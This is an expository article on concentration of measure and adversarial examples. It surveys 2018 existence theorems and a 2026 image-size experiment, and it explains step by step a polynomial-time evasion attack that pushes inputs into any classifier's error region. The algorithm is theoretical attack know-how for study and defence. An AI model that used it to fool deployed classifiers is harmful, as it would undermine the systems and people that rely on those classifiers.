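# Computational Concentration of Measure and Polynomial-Time Adversarial Attacks

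## Concentration of measure and what an attacker has to do

In many high-dimensional probability distributions, every set of points with non-negligible probability lies close to almost every point of the space. This property is called concentration of measure, and mathematicians have studied it for most of a century. Computational concentration is the stronger property that an efficient algorithm, given a random point, can find a nearby point in the set. This concept dates from 2018 and grew out of research on the security of machine learning.

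Adversarial examples link the two subjects. A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "stop sign" to a photograph, and an adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. Interest rose sharply when Christian Szegedy and his co-workers showed pairs of images that look the same to a person but that a neural network labels differently. Researchers proposed defences, and other researchers broke many of them. Theorists then asked whether adversarial examples are unavoidable for some distributions of inputs and, if so, whether computational hardness could at least keep an attacker from finding them, as it does with a cryptographic key that is known to exist.

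### Spaces, distances and neighbourhoods

A metric probability space is a set of points with a distance between any two of them and a probability distribution over them. The points here are mostly vectors x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where n is the dimension. In a product distribution the coordinates are independent, but they can have different distributions. A coordinate can be a number, a bit, a letter or a whole labelled training example.

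The Hamming distance between two vectors is the number of coordinates in which they differ. Numerical vectors can also be compared by their ℓp distance, (Σ|xᵢ − yᵢ|^p)^(1/p), which is Euclidean distance when p = 2 and the sum of the absolute differences when p = 1. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest absolute difference in any coordinate. On bit strings, the Hamming and ℓ1 distances are equal. On other vectors they can differ greatly, because Hamming distance ignores the size of each change. An attacker with a Hamming budget of ten can change up to ten pixels by any amount, while an attacker with a small ℓ∞ budget can change every pixel, but only slightly.

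The r-neighbourhood S_r of a set S contains all points within distance r of S. For each ε and r, the concentration function gives the smallest probability that S_r can have when S has probability at least ε. Textbooks usually fix ε at 1/2 and measure the probability outside S_r instead. For example, *Concentration inequalities* (Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart, 2012) defines α(r) as the largest probability that can remain outside the r-neighbourhood of a set of probability at least 1/2.

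The function α also gives bounds for sets with probability below 1/2. Suppose S has probability ε and α(r) < ε. Then S_r has probability above 1/2. Otherwise, the set of points outside S_r would have probability at least 1/2, so its r-neighbourhood would have probability above 1 − ε and would meet S. This is impossible because every point outside S_r is farther than r from S. Since S_r has probability above 1/2, expanding it by a further distance r′ leaves out a set of probability at most α(r′).

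A sequence of spaces of growing dimension n is a normal Lévy family if α(r) ≤ k₁·exp(−k₂r²n) for constants k₁ and k₂. This formula assumes that distances are scaled so that typical ones are about 1. Unscaled Hamming distances run up to n, so the exponent becomes −k₂r²/n, and the bound starts to fall substantially when r is of order √n. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) lists known examples: the sphere and the Gaussian distribution under Euclidean distance, and the set of all permutations and every product distribution under Hamming distance.

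Not every high-dimensional distribution is concentrated. For example, a distribution over n-bit strings could produce all zeros or all ones, each with probability 1/2. The set containing only the all-zeros string then has probability 1/2, but the remaining probability is on a string at the maximum distance n from it. The coordinates in this example are completely dependent on each other, so the next argument, which requires independence, doesn't apply.

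### From bounded differences to a budget of order √n

Let f be a function of n independent coordinates whose value moves by at most 1 when a single coordinate changes. The bounded-differences inequality, which also goes by the name of McDiarmid's inequality, bounds how often f strays from its average E[f]. For every t ≥ 0,

P(f ≤ E[f] − t) ≤ exp(−2t²/n) and P(f ≥ E[f] + t) ≤ exp(−2t²/n).

The usual proof reveals the coordinates one at a time and tracks the expected value of f given the coordinates revealed so far. Each new coordinate changes this expectation by a random step that averages zero and lies in an interval of length at most 1. Hoeffding's lemma bounds the average of exp(s × step) by exp(s²/8). Combining the n steps gives exp(s²n/8), which Markov's inequality turns into the tail bound exp(−st + s²n/8). Setting s = 4t/n gives the stated exponent.

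We get concentration by applying the inequality to the distance from a set. Let S be a set with probability ε > 0 under a product distribution, let f(x) be the Hamming distance from x to S, and let a be the average of f. Changing one coordinate of x changes f by at most 1, so f satisfies the inequality's condition.

- *Lower tail.* The distance f is zero exactly on S. Setting t = a gives ε = P(f = 0) ≤ exp(−2a²/n), and hence a ≤ √(n·ln(1/ε)/2).
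- *Upper tail.* Setting t = √(n·ln(1/δ)/2) gives P(f ≥ a + t) ≤ δ.

All but a δ fraction of points therefore lie within

r = √(n/2) · (√ln(1/ε) + √ln(1/δ))

of S. Zhao, in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*, writes out this argument for uniformly random bit strings with ε = δ. Nothing in it depends on the bits, though, and it carries over to any product distribution. The set S may have any shape whatever. The lower-tail half is also useful alone, because it bounds the average distance to S, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who may spend more on some inputs than on others.

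Papers on attacks often use another form of the result, due to Michel Talagrand, which bounds the probability outside S_r by exp(−r²/n)/ε. Setting this bound equal to δ gives r = √(n·ln(1/(εδ))). This radius equals the McDiarmid radius when ε = δ and is otherwise larger by at most a small constant factor.

The study of concentration of measure began in geometry and later moved into probability. Paul Lévy showed that on a sphere, among all sets of a given probability, round caps have the smallest neighbourhoods. Boucheron and colleagues credit Vitali Milman with first recognising the wider importance of concentration, in a proof from the early 1970s about sections of convex bodies. Information theorists, including Katalin Marton, proved weaker versions for product distributions, known as the blowing-up lemma. In *Computational Concentration of Measure*, Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019)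 trace the full-strength version to work including a 1986 book by Milman and Gideon Schechtman, where it is implicit, and papers by Colin McDiarmid (1989) and Talagrand (1995), where it is explicit.

### A cube with 10,000 dimensions

Consider strings of n = 10,000 fair random bits (the uniform distribution on {0,1}ⁿ), with ε = δ = 0.01. Let S be the 1% of strings with the fewest ones. The number of ones is very nearly normal with mean 5,000 and standard deviation 50, so the cutoff for S is about 2.33 standard deviations, or 116 ones, below the mean. Each flip changes the count by one, so a string with 5,000 ones needs about 116 flips to enter S. Since 99% of strings have at most 116 more ones than average, about 233 flips, or 2.3% of the coordinates, are enough for 99% of strings. By comparison, two random strings differ in about 5,000 coordinates.

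The general formula gives √5,000 × (2.146 + 2.146), or about 303 flips. This is more than 233 because the formula covers every product distribution. On the uniform cube, 233 flips are enough for every set of probability 0.01. Harper's 1966 theorem shows that Hamming balls, meaning all strings within some distance of a centre, have the smallest neighbourhoods there for their size, and S is a Hamming ball around the all-zeros string. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives the two figures as roughly 2.34√n and 3.04√n. To bring half of the strings into S, the figures are 1.17√n and 1.52√n.

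The general bound grows slowly as S gets rarer. If S shrinks from one string in a hundred to one in a million and δ stays at 0.01, it rises from 303 flips to about 415. In higher dimensions, the attacker needs to flip a smaller fraction of the string. With a million bits and ε = δ = 0.01, the exact figure is about 2,330 flips, or 0.23% of the string.

### What counts as an adversarial example

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained classifier unchanged and alters its input within a perturbation budget r. The classifier gives an input x the label h(x), and the true label is c(x). The error region is the set of inputs where h(x) ≠ c(x), and its probability ε is the classifier's ordinary error rate. The adversarial risk at budget r is the probability that a random input is within distance r of some point in the error region, which is the probability of the error region's r-neighbourhood.

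So everything above applies with the error region as S. If inputs are uniform on the 10,000-dimensional cube and a classifier errs on 1% of them, 99% of inputs have a misclassified input within about 233 flips, whatever the classifier's design. Several groups published existence theorems of this type in 2018.

The literature contains three definitions of a successful adversarial example, and Diochnos and colleagues sort them by what the new label h(x′) has to differ from, where x′ is the altered version of x:

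- *Error region:* h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier is wrong about the altered input.
- *Prediction change:* h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier's answer has changed, whatever the truth may be.
- *Corrupted input:* h(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier has failed to recover the true label of the original.

If no permitted change alters the true label, the error-region and corrupted-input definitions agree. If the classifier also labels the original input correctly, all three definitions agree. Image recognition with invisible perturbations nearly meets both conditions, which explains why much applied work ignores the distinction.

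Without those conditions, the definitions can give very different results. A perfect classifier has no error region, so its adversarial risk is zero under the error-region definition. Under the other two, it can still count as fragile, because a small perturbation can push an input across a nearby true class boundary, and the classifier will then correctly change its answer.

Diochnos and colleagues also give a case where the difference is reversed. A learner must find a rule of the form "answer yes if all the listed bits are 1" on strings of 100 random bits. A classic algorithm starts with the rule that lists all 100 bits and removes bits when it sees positive examples. If the true rule lists 20 bits, only about one string in a million is positive, so a training set of some 7,000 almost never contains a positive example, and the learner keeps its initial rule. That rule is wrong on only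 about one string in a million. An attacker has to turn every 0 into a 1 to change its prediction on a typical string, which takes about 50 flips. Reaching the error region only requires setting the 20 bits of the true rule to 1, which takes about 10 flips, so the classifier looks five times as robust when measured by changes in its prediction.

Applied to the error region, the concentration argument yields an input that the classifier gets wrong, but it does not guarantee that this input has the same true label as the original. On the cube, 233 flips may well turn a "yes" string into a "no" string, and the attack then succeeds because the classifier mislabels the new string. If an adversarial example must keep the original's true label, the argument needs the extra assumption that no change within the budget alters that label.

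### What the attacker can see and compute

The statements so far concern only whether bad points exist. Adversarial risk counts an input as vulnerable if a bad point lies within the budget, even if no feasible computation could find it. An attacker with unlimited computation and complete descriptions of h, c and the distribution could find the nearest bad point, but a real attacker has limited computation and incomplete information.

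The standard model gives the less powerful attacker three black boxes, or oracles, which it can query but not inspect. One returns the classifier's label for any input, another returns the true label, and the third, the sampler, returns fresh random draws from the input distribution. The attacker can tell whether a point lies in the error region by comparing its two labels, so the two label oracles together form a membership oracle for that region. Etesami and colleagues state their results in terms of a membership oracle for an arbitrary set S and a sampler for the distribution. Access to the true labels is the most demanding of these assumptions. For photographs, it would require a person, or something as good as a person, to label whatever the attacker submits. An attacker who only wants to change the prediction doesn't need the true labels, because the target set is then the inputs that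 the classifier labels differently from the original.

As in cryptography, an attack is efficient if it runs in polynomial time. Its number of steps, counting each query as one, may grow no faster than some polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. The dependence on 1/ε is hard to avoid when the attacker has only black-box access. A hundred random draws will hit an error region of probability 0.01 once on average, but no realistic number of draws is likely to hit one of probability 2^(−100). A probability is non-negligible if it is at least 1 over some polynomial in n.

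On the cube, an attacker has no realistic hope of reaching S by testing nearby points with the membership oracle, either exhaustively or at random. More than 10^478 strings lie within 233 flips of any given string, far too many to try. If the attacker instead starts from a string with exactly 5,000 ones and flips 233 positions at random, about half the flips remove a one and half add a one. The number of ones therefore typically changes by no more than 15 or so, while reaching S requires a change of 116, and the chance of landing in S is below one in 10^14. Etesami and colleagues use a set of the same type, the strings with fewer ones than average, to show that random sampling close to the starting point has an exponentially small chance of success.

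An attacker who knew the rule behind S would turn ones into zeros. A black-box attacker does not know the rule, and near the starting point the membership oracle almost always returns no, so its answers don't show which changes lead toward S. The attacker can instead use the partial expectation, which is the probability of ending in S when the first i coordinates are fixed and the rest are random. An attacker can estimate it by holding those coordinates in place, drawing the others from the sampler many times and counting how often the oracle returns yes. Ten thousand draws give a typical error of at most half a percentage point. Comparing the estimates for different values of coordinate i shows which value makes S more likely, even when S is still far off. The first polynomial-time attack on product distributions, from 2018, chooses its changes this way.

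## 2018: proofs that adversarial examples exist under concentrated distributions

Five papers in 2018 used concentration of measure, or the isoperimetric inequalities behind it, to prove that adversarial examples exist. An isoperimetric inequality gives the smallest neighbourhood that a set of a given probability can have. Lévy's result about round caps does this for the sphere. The papers differ in which input distributions they cover and in whether the classifier must already make some errors.

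### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, is the earliest of the five papers and studies a toy problem. In it, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained neural networks to tell two concentric spheres apart in 500 dimensions. Every input has a random direction and a length of either 1 or 1.3, and the label records which. A program could classify every input correctly by comparing its length with 1.15.

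One network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, was trained on 50 million examples and then made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers still found errors by starting from random points and taking small steps that increased the network's loss. After each step they rescaled the point to its original length, so it stayed on its sphere and kept its true label. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

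They proved that if a classifier errs on a fraction ε of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about z/√n, where z is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the top ε of a normal distribution. The proof uses the fact that, among all regions of probability ε, a round cap is the farthest on average from a random point on the sphere. In high dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is nearly normal with standard deviation 1/√n. Most points therefore lie close to the equator, and a cap of probability ε begins only about z/√n above it.

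For an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33 and the bound in 500 dimensions is about 0.10. To double that bound, a classifier would have to cut its error rate to about one in 600,000. At one error in ten million, the bound is only 0.23.

Gilmer and colleagues then trained 60 networks with three architectures and training sets of different sizes, and measured the error rate and average distance to the nearest error at several stages of training. All three architectures came close to the theoretical limit, including one with eight layers and 29 million parameters. On this problem, then, a network can become much more robust only by making fewer errors. They found no such match on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A network with 0.7% error had errors at an average distance of 1.3, while an artificial error region of probability 1% was 6.59 away on average.

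### From the sphere to every normal Lévy family

Diochnos and colleagues proved the corresponding result for uniformly random bit strings, using Harper's theorem about Hamming balls. Besides the worst-case figures given earlier, they showed that an attacker can make a classifier with 1% error fail on every input by flipping an average of at most 1.53√n bits for every n, and at most 1.17√n in the limit of large n.

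Exact isoperimetric inequalities exist for only a few spaces, but Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that the argument needs only an upper bound on the concentration function. A classifier's adversarial risk at budget r is P(E_r), where E is its error region and E_r is the set of points within distance r of E. Concentration gives a lower bound on P(E_r) for every set E of probability ε, and therefore on the adversarial risk of every classifier with error rate ε, whatever the true labels are.

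By the two-stage expansion in the previous section, a budget of r₁ + r₂ is enough for all but a fraction δ of inputs if α(r₁) < ε and α(r₂) ≤ δ. For a normal Lévy family, where α(r) ≤ k₁·exp(−k₂r²n), solving for r₁ and r₂ gives the general theorem: the adversarial risk is at least 1 − δ at every budget above

r = (√ln(k₁/ε) + √ln(k₁/δ)) / √(k₂n).

The published statement puts both logarithms under a single square root, which gives a slightly smaller radius, but the proof yields the sum of two square roots. The average distance from an input to the error region has a similar bound, ((1 − ε)·√ln(k₁/ε) + k₁·√π/2) / √(k₂n).

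These formulas use normalised distances. In unscaled Hamming distance, 1/√n becomes √n. Talagrand's inequality gives k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1 for every product distribution, so the budget in changed coordinates is √n·(√ln(2/ε) + √ln(2/δ)). With n = 10,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, the budget is about 460 changes. The direct McDiarmid argument gave 303 and the exact answer for random bits was 233, so the theorem is more general but has a worse constant.

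A low error rate gives little protection, because the fraction of coordinates an adversary must change tends to zero as the number of coordinates n grows, unless the error rate is exponentially small in n.

The theorem also applies to several spaces that the earlier proofs did not cover, such as the solid cube and solid ball under Euclidean distance, and the group of rotations of n-dimensional space. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) also uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations, applying it to image-processing networks with random weights.

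### Why √n is a small distance

A budget of √n grows with the dimension, but typical distances grow faster. Two random bit strings differ in about n/2 places, so √n changes are a fraction 2/√n of that distance. Papers on Euclidean distance report budgets that look different because they scale their spaces differently. The table compares three spaces by how far any region of probability 1% must be expanded to cover at least half of all inputs.

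| Inputs and distance | Typical distance between two inputs | Expansion from 1% to half | Ratio at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere of radius 1, Euclidean | √2 | about 2.33/√n | 1.6% |
| Gaussian with unit variances, Euclidean | about √(2n) | 2.33 | 1.6% |
| Uniform random bits, Hamming | about n/2 | about 1.17√n | 2.3% |

In all three spaces the ratio falls as 1/√n, but a change with a small ratio can still be visible. For example, replacing a few hundred pixels of a photograph with arbitrary colours can leave obvious specks. None of the theorems deals with human perception.

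### Classifiers that make no errors

The theorem about error regions doesn't cover a perfect classifier, which has no error region to expand, however concentrated the inputs are.

On the concentric spheres, perfect classifiers exist and training can find them. Gilmer and colleagues built a network that squares its hidden values, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients. The network is perfect if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² and 1. Training on unlimited data brought all 500 into that range, and the network had no adversarial examples on the spheres. When the network was trained on a million examples, most of the coefficients fell outside the range. This second network still made no errors on 20 million random inputs, because the effects of the wrong coefficients mostly cancelled out, but an attacker could find inputs where they didn't cancel and the network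 was wrong.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another robust method for concentric spheres. The method links any two data points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above √2. With high probability, this links points on the inner sphere to each other and leaves points on the outer sphere isolated. Moving a new input slightly doesn't change this pattern, so its label stays the same.

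Two of the 2018 papers cover perfect classifiers by using a different definition of success. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, use the prediction-change definition. They assume that a generator produces each image from d independent standard normal numbers, its latent input, and that moving the latent input by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt. If the classifier gives no label to more than half of the images, then the fraction of images with a differently labelled image within distance r is at least

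1 − √(π/2)·exp(−r²/(2L²)).

The proof works in the latent space. For any label, the latent inputs that receive some other label have probability at least 1/2. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that a short move reaches this set from almost everywhere, and because the generator is smooth, a short latent move changes the image only slightly. At r = 2L the bound is 83%. Suppose we scale images to have the same average length as their latent inputs. That length is at least √(d − 1), so a change of 2L is small compared with it when the generator is smooth and d is large.

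Fawzi and colleagues also calculated the bound for real data, using a generator with 100 latent variables. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the bound implies that for any classifier, a quarter of the images can be given a different answer by a change of at most 10% of the image's norm. A change of 0.2% was enough for a network trained to resist attacks, and about 0.02% for ordinary networks. The theorem therefore accounts for only a small part of these networks' fragility, since a classifier could be about 50 times as robust as the best one they tested without contradicting it.

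The bound also applies to human vision, since a person who labels images is a classifier. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small changes cannot fool people, no generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional can describe natural images.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replaced the generator with a condition on how densely each class fills the space. Their main setting is the solid cube, where every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a class has probability density at most U, where the uniform distribution has density 1, and the classifier assigns that class at most half of the cube. Then, with probability at least

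1 − U·exp(−πr²)/(2πr),

the classifier either mislabels a random member of the class or gives a wrong label to some point within Euclidean distance r of it. The points that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half the cube, so the volume farther than r from them is at most exp(−πr²)/(2πr). The class can place at most U times that much probability there. A similar theorem holds on the sphere.

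"Wrong" here has the corrupted-input meaning, so even a perfect classifier counts as vulnerable near the boundary between two true classes.

For a uniformly distributed class (U = 1), the bound is over 99% at r = 1, while two random points in the 10,000-dimensional cube are about 41 apart. The bound weakens as U grows. If every pixel in a class is confined to one half of its range, the class fills only a fraction 2^(−n) of the cube, and U is at least 2ⁿ. The bound then guarantees nothing until r reaches about 0.47√n, which is more than the typical distance between two random points, 0.41√n. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the data distribution matters more than the dimension.

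### A test with images of different sizes

If U stayed bounded as images grew, the sufficient Euclidean distance r would stay about constant, so the mean squared change per pixel value, r²/n, would fall in proportion to 1/n. If larger images only repeated each pixel of smaller ones, a classifier could average the repeated pixels, and the necessary change per pixel would not fall.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured how the input dimension n affects robustness in practice. They shrank the images of three high-resolution datasets to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, which raised n 39-fold, from 12,288 to 480,000, while keeping the subject matter the same. For each dataset and size they trained four kinds of network, each in an ordinary version and with three defences, for a total of 192 networks.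 They then searched for the smallest change to each image that made a network err, and recorded the mean squared change that was enough for 90% of the images the network had classified correctly. The table gives this figure for the most robust network at the smallest and largest sizes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and task | 64 pixels a side | 400 pixels a side | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
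| Food-30: name the dish | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6-fold |
| VegSeed: name the vegetable seed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 15-fold |
| ResynthDB: name the AI image generator | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 23-fold |

On Food-30, the typical change per pixel value fell from about 4.5 to 1.9 brightness levels out of 255. A ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples was the most robust network at every size. On the other two datasets, the most robust network varied with size, so their figures partly reflect differences in network design.

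Larger images were therefore easier to attack, as the theorems suggest, but the fall was slower than 1/n in all three datasets. The total Euclidean distance rose, from about 2.0 to 5.2 on Food-30, whereas it would have stayed about constant if the density had been bounded.

The researchers also found that the density condition was far from satisfied. They fitted a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most, and calculated its volume as exp(−λn). The average λ for VegSeed rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96. With λ = 2.91, U is at least exp(2.91n), and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is vacuous until the mean squared change reaches about 0.9. The attacks needed less than a thousandth of that. (The formula above includes Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' correction of a misprint in the bound.) The box estimate is rough,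 because most of the images behind it were flipped, rotated or cropped copies of a few hundred originals per class. But λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the bound to apply to such small changes.

The experiment confirms that vulnerability grows with image size, but not that concentration is the reason. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of neural networks.

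### Existence and search

None of the 2018 theorems gives a method for finding an adversarial example. The proofs assume the attacker can pick one within the budget. The search that Gilmer and colleagues used on the spheres needs access to the network's internals and may fail even when an error is close. They note that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

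Etesami and colleagues therefore treat the existence of an attack and the existence of a polynomial-time attack as separate results. A defender could accept every theorem in this section and still hope to build a classifier whose errors are close to almost every input but too hard for an attacker with limited computing power to find. The theorems leave open whether this is possible even when the inputs come from a product distribution.

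## 2018: the first polynomial-time attack on product distributions

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, answered this question for product distributions under Hamming distance. Their polynomial-time attack moves almost every input into the error region of any classifier with a constant error rate, changing O(√n) of its n coordinates on average, so computational hardness can't protect such a classifier. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the error rate falls, and for inputs with 10,000 coordinates it no longer applies at an error rate of 1%.

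The attack adapts a method from research on coin flipping between parties who don't trust each other.

### Steering a sequence of random bits

In 1985, Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial asked how n parties on a broadcast channel can produce a common random bit when an adversary may take over some of them while the protocol runs. In the simplest method, every party announces a random bit and the majority decides. This method withstands about √n takeovers, and Ben-Or and Linial conjectured that no protocol can do better. Haitner and Karidi-Heller (2020) proved this for protocols with any number of rounds in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip*.

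When each party sends one message, the problem looks much like an evasion attack. The messages are the coordinates of a random vector, S is the set of vectors that produce the adversary's preferred outcome, and each takeover lets the adversary choose one coordinate.

Lichtenstein, Linial and Saks (1989), in *Some extremal problems arising from discrete control processes*, solved the case where every message is a single bit. In their model, a source produces n fair bits one after another, and a controller who wants the string to land in a set S can fix some of them. They proved that, among sets of a given size, the hardest to reach are those consisting of all strings with at least t ones. To reach such a set, a controller who can fix k bits does best by setting the first k to 1.

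For example, let S be the 1% of 10,000-bit strings with the most ones. The controller needs about 460 interventions for a 99% chance of success. About half of those bits would have been 1 anyway, so the string changes in about 230 places, which is consistent with the 233 flips from Harper's theorem.

For an arbitrary set, the controller can find its best strategy recursively. At each bit, it compares the chances of success if it forces a 1, forces a 0 or leaves the bit alone, assuming it follows the best strategy for the remaining bits. Solving the recursion directly takes exponential time because it runs through every possible string.

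Kalai, Komargodski and Raz (2018), in *A Lower Bound for Adaptively-Secure Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols*, found a simpler strategy that needs slightly more interventions. They credit Cleve and Impagliazzo with an earlier, related argument. Before each bit, the controller looks at the partial expectation, which is the probability of ending in S given the bits so far. Since the next bit is fair, one of its values raises the partial expectation by as much as the other lowers it. If this amount is at least 1/(√n·log²n), the controller fixes the bit at the better value. Otherwise, it leaves the bit to chance.

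The bits left to chance have little effect in total. Each one moves the partial expectation by less than the threshold and is as likely to raise it as to lower it, so the moves mostly cancel, and their sum exceeds 1/log n only with negligible probability. The fixed bits always raise the partial expectation. Once every bit is set, the partial expectation must be exactly 0 or 1. If it started at a constant such as 0.3, it almost certainly hasn't fallen to 0, so it has reached 1. The controller also can't have fixed many more than √n·log²n bits, because each one raised the partial expectation by at least the threshold and the total rise is at most about 1.

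### Coordinates with many possible values

In most classification problems, a coordinate can take many values. Kalai and colleagues also gave an attack for protocols with messages of any length, but Mahloujifar and Mahmoody could not use it on classifiers, for two reasons.

The general attack takes exponential time because it works backwards through the tree of all possible message sequences. At every node, it computes the expected outcome under attack and a penalty for the interventions still to come. The adversary needs these values to decide whether an intervention is worthwhile.

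The general attack also guarantees control in only one direction, which the adversary can't choose. For some protocols, it can force a 0 but not a 1. That is enough to break a coin-flipping protocol, but an adversary attacking a classifier needs the direction that makes an error more likely.

In the coin-flipping model, the adversary must decide whether to take over a party before seeing its message, and no strategy can remove the resulting problem of direction. Suppose that each of 10,000 coordinates has a one-in-10,000 chance of taking a "bad" value, and that S contains all vectors without any bad value. The probability of S is about 37%. An adversary can keep the vector out of S with a single intervention, by making one coordinate bad. But to bring it into S with probability 99%, an adversary who can't see the values in advance must fix about 9,900 coordinates, since any of them might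 otherwise turn out bad. An adversary who sees each value first only has to replace the bad ones, and there is one on average.

An attacker can see a classifier's input before changing it. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody used this extra information to design a polynomial-time attack that always increases the probability of S.

### The algorithm

The attack starts from a random input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and builds an altered input v = (v₁, …, vₙ), one coordinate at a time. Suppose it has already chosen v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁. The *gain* of a value at position i is the change in the partial expectation when coordinate i takes that value, compared with leaving the coordinate random. With a threshold τ, the attack proceeds as follows for each i from 1 to n:

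1. Draw many candidate values for coordinate i from the sampler, estimate the gain of each, and call the best candidate w.
2. If the gain of w is at least τ, set vᵢ = w.
3. Otherwise, estimate the gain of the original value xᵢ. If xᵢ lowers the partial expectation by at least τ, set vᵢ = w.
4. If neither condition holds, keep the original value, vᵢ = xᵢ.

The attack estimates each partial expectation from random draws, as described earlier.

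Step 3 is the important addition to the single-bit strategy. In the example with bad values, step 2 never applies because a good value raises the partial expectation by at most about 0.0001, which is below the threshold. A bad value lowers the partial expectation to zero, so step 3 replaces that value.

The candidates in step 1 may miss a value that has a large gain but rarely occurs. This does little harm, because the original input is also unlikely to contain such a value.

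In their introduction, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody sketch a simpler version that replaces every value that lowers the partial expectation, however slightly. The version they analyse replaces a value only if the drop is at least τ. This threshold matters when an input has many coordinates that hardly affect membership in S. About half of their values may lower the partial expectation very slightly, and replacing them all would use up a large budget for almost no benefit.

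The algorithm depends on the coordinates being independent. After it changes the first coordinate, the rest of x still looks like a fresh random draw, so the partial expectation remains an accurate prediction of what follows. This doesn't hold for a distribution that produces only all zeros or all ones. If S contains the all-ones string and x is all zeros, changing the first bit to 1 raises the partial expectation to 1, since the only string the distribution produces that starts with 1 is all ones. But the remaining bits of x are still zeros, and the attacker would have to change them all.

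### Proof that the attack reaches the target set

Suppose for now that the attack can compute every partial expectation exactly. The partial expectation starts at ε, the probability of S. It ends at 1 if v is in S and at 0 if it isn't, so the gains of v₁, …, vₙ add up to either 1 − ε or −ε.

A replaced coordinate never has a negative gain, because a randomly drawn value has an average gain of zero and the best value's gain is at least the average. The attack can therefore fail only if the kept coordinates lower the partial expectation by a total of at least ε.

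Let tᵢ be the gain of coordinate i if the attack keeps it, and 0 if the attack replaces it. These steps have two properties:

- *Each step is small.* Every tᵢ lies between −τ and τ, since the attack would otherwise have replaced the coordinate.
- *The steps don't tend downwards.* The gain of a randomly drawn value averages zero. Step 3 removes some of the negative gains and counts them as 0, which can only raise the average. So, whatever happened earlier, the average of tᵢ is at least 0.

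Azuma's inequality applies to such sequences. It resembles the bounded-differences inequality but allows each step to depend on the earlier ones. For n steps with these two properties and any s ≥ 0,

P(t₁ + … + tₙ ≤ −s) ≤ exp(−s²/(2nτ²)).

Setting s = ε bounds the probability of failure by exp(−ε²/(2nτ²)). To make this equal to δ, the attacker chooses

τ = ε / √(2n·ln(1/δ)).

For constant ε and δ, the threshold is therefore of order 1/√n. With a larger threshold, random fluctuations from the kept coordinates could reduce the probability from its initial value ε to zero.

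### Why the attack makes few changes

The bound on the number of changes comes from comparing the attack with making no changes. If the attack left coordinate i alone, the average gain there would be zero. When step 2 applies, the attack always replaces the coordinate and gains at least τ. When step 3 applies, it replaces a value whose gain is at most −τ with one whose gain is at least 0, which improves the gain by at least τ. At each position, the average gain is therefore at least τ times the probability of a replacement.

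Adding this up over all positions, the average total gain is at least τ times the average number of replacements. The total gain can't exceed 1 − ε, so the attack replaces at most

(1 − ε)/τ = ((1 − ε)/ε) · √(2n·ln(1/δ))

coordinates on average. The Hamming distance between x and v can be smaller still, because w is sometimes equal to the value it replaces.

### The cost of estimating probabilities

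A real attacker can only estimate the partial expectations. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody therefore proved a version of Azuma's inequality that still holds if the steps occasionally exceed the limit and their averages fall slightly below zero. They also lowered the threshold to τ = ε/(1.9·√(n·ln(2/δ))), which leaves room for estimation errors.

Their theorem covers every product distribution and every set S of probability ε. Given a membership oracle and a sampler, the attack turns a random input into a member of S with probability at least 1 − δ. It has an average budget of

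(2/ε) · √(n·ln(2/δ))

changed coordinates, and its running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of bits that describe a coordinate. The attack is online, meaning that it chooses vᵢ without looking at any later coordinate of x. It also uses only values that the distribution can produce.

The proof gives a very large polynomial running time, of order n¹²·ℓ/(εδ)⁵, where ℓ is the number of bits per coordinate. With n = 10,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, an attacker who used the published sample sizes would make about 10³⁰ oracle queries for a single input, which no computer could carry out. A practical attacker could use far fewer samples, but the proof would no longer apply.

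The problem resembles approximate nearest-neighbour search, in which a program receives a list of points and must quickly find one close to a query. Here, though, S can be far too large to list, and the attacker can access it only through the oracle. Unlike a typical search algorithm, the attack doesn't have to come near the shortest possible distance for each input, as long as the average distance stays within the budget.

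### Consequences for classifiers

If S is the error region of a classifier, the theorem gives an evasion attack. An attacker who can query the classifier and the true labels, and who can sample inputs, can raise the probability of an error from ε to 1 − δ within the same average budget. The attack works regardless of how the classifier was produced, so a new training procedure or architecture can help only if it lowers the error rate. Choosing a classifier whose errors form a complicated pattern does not help.

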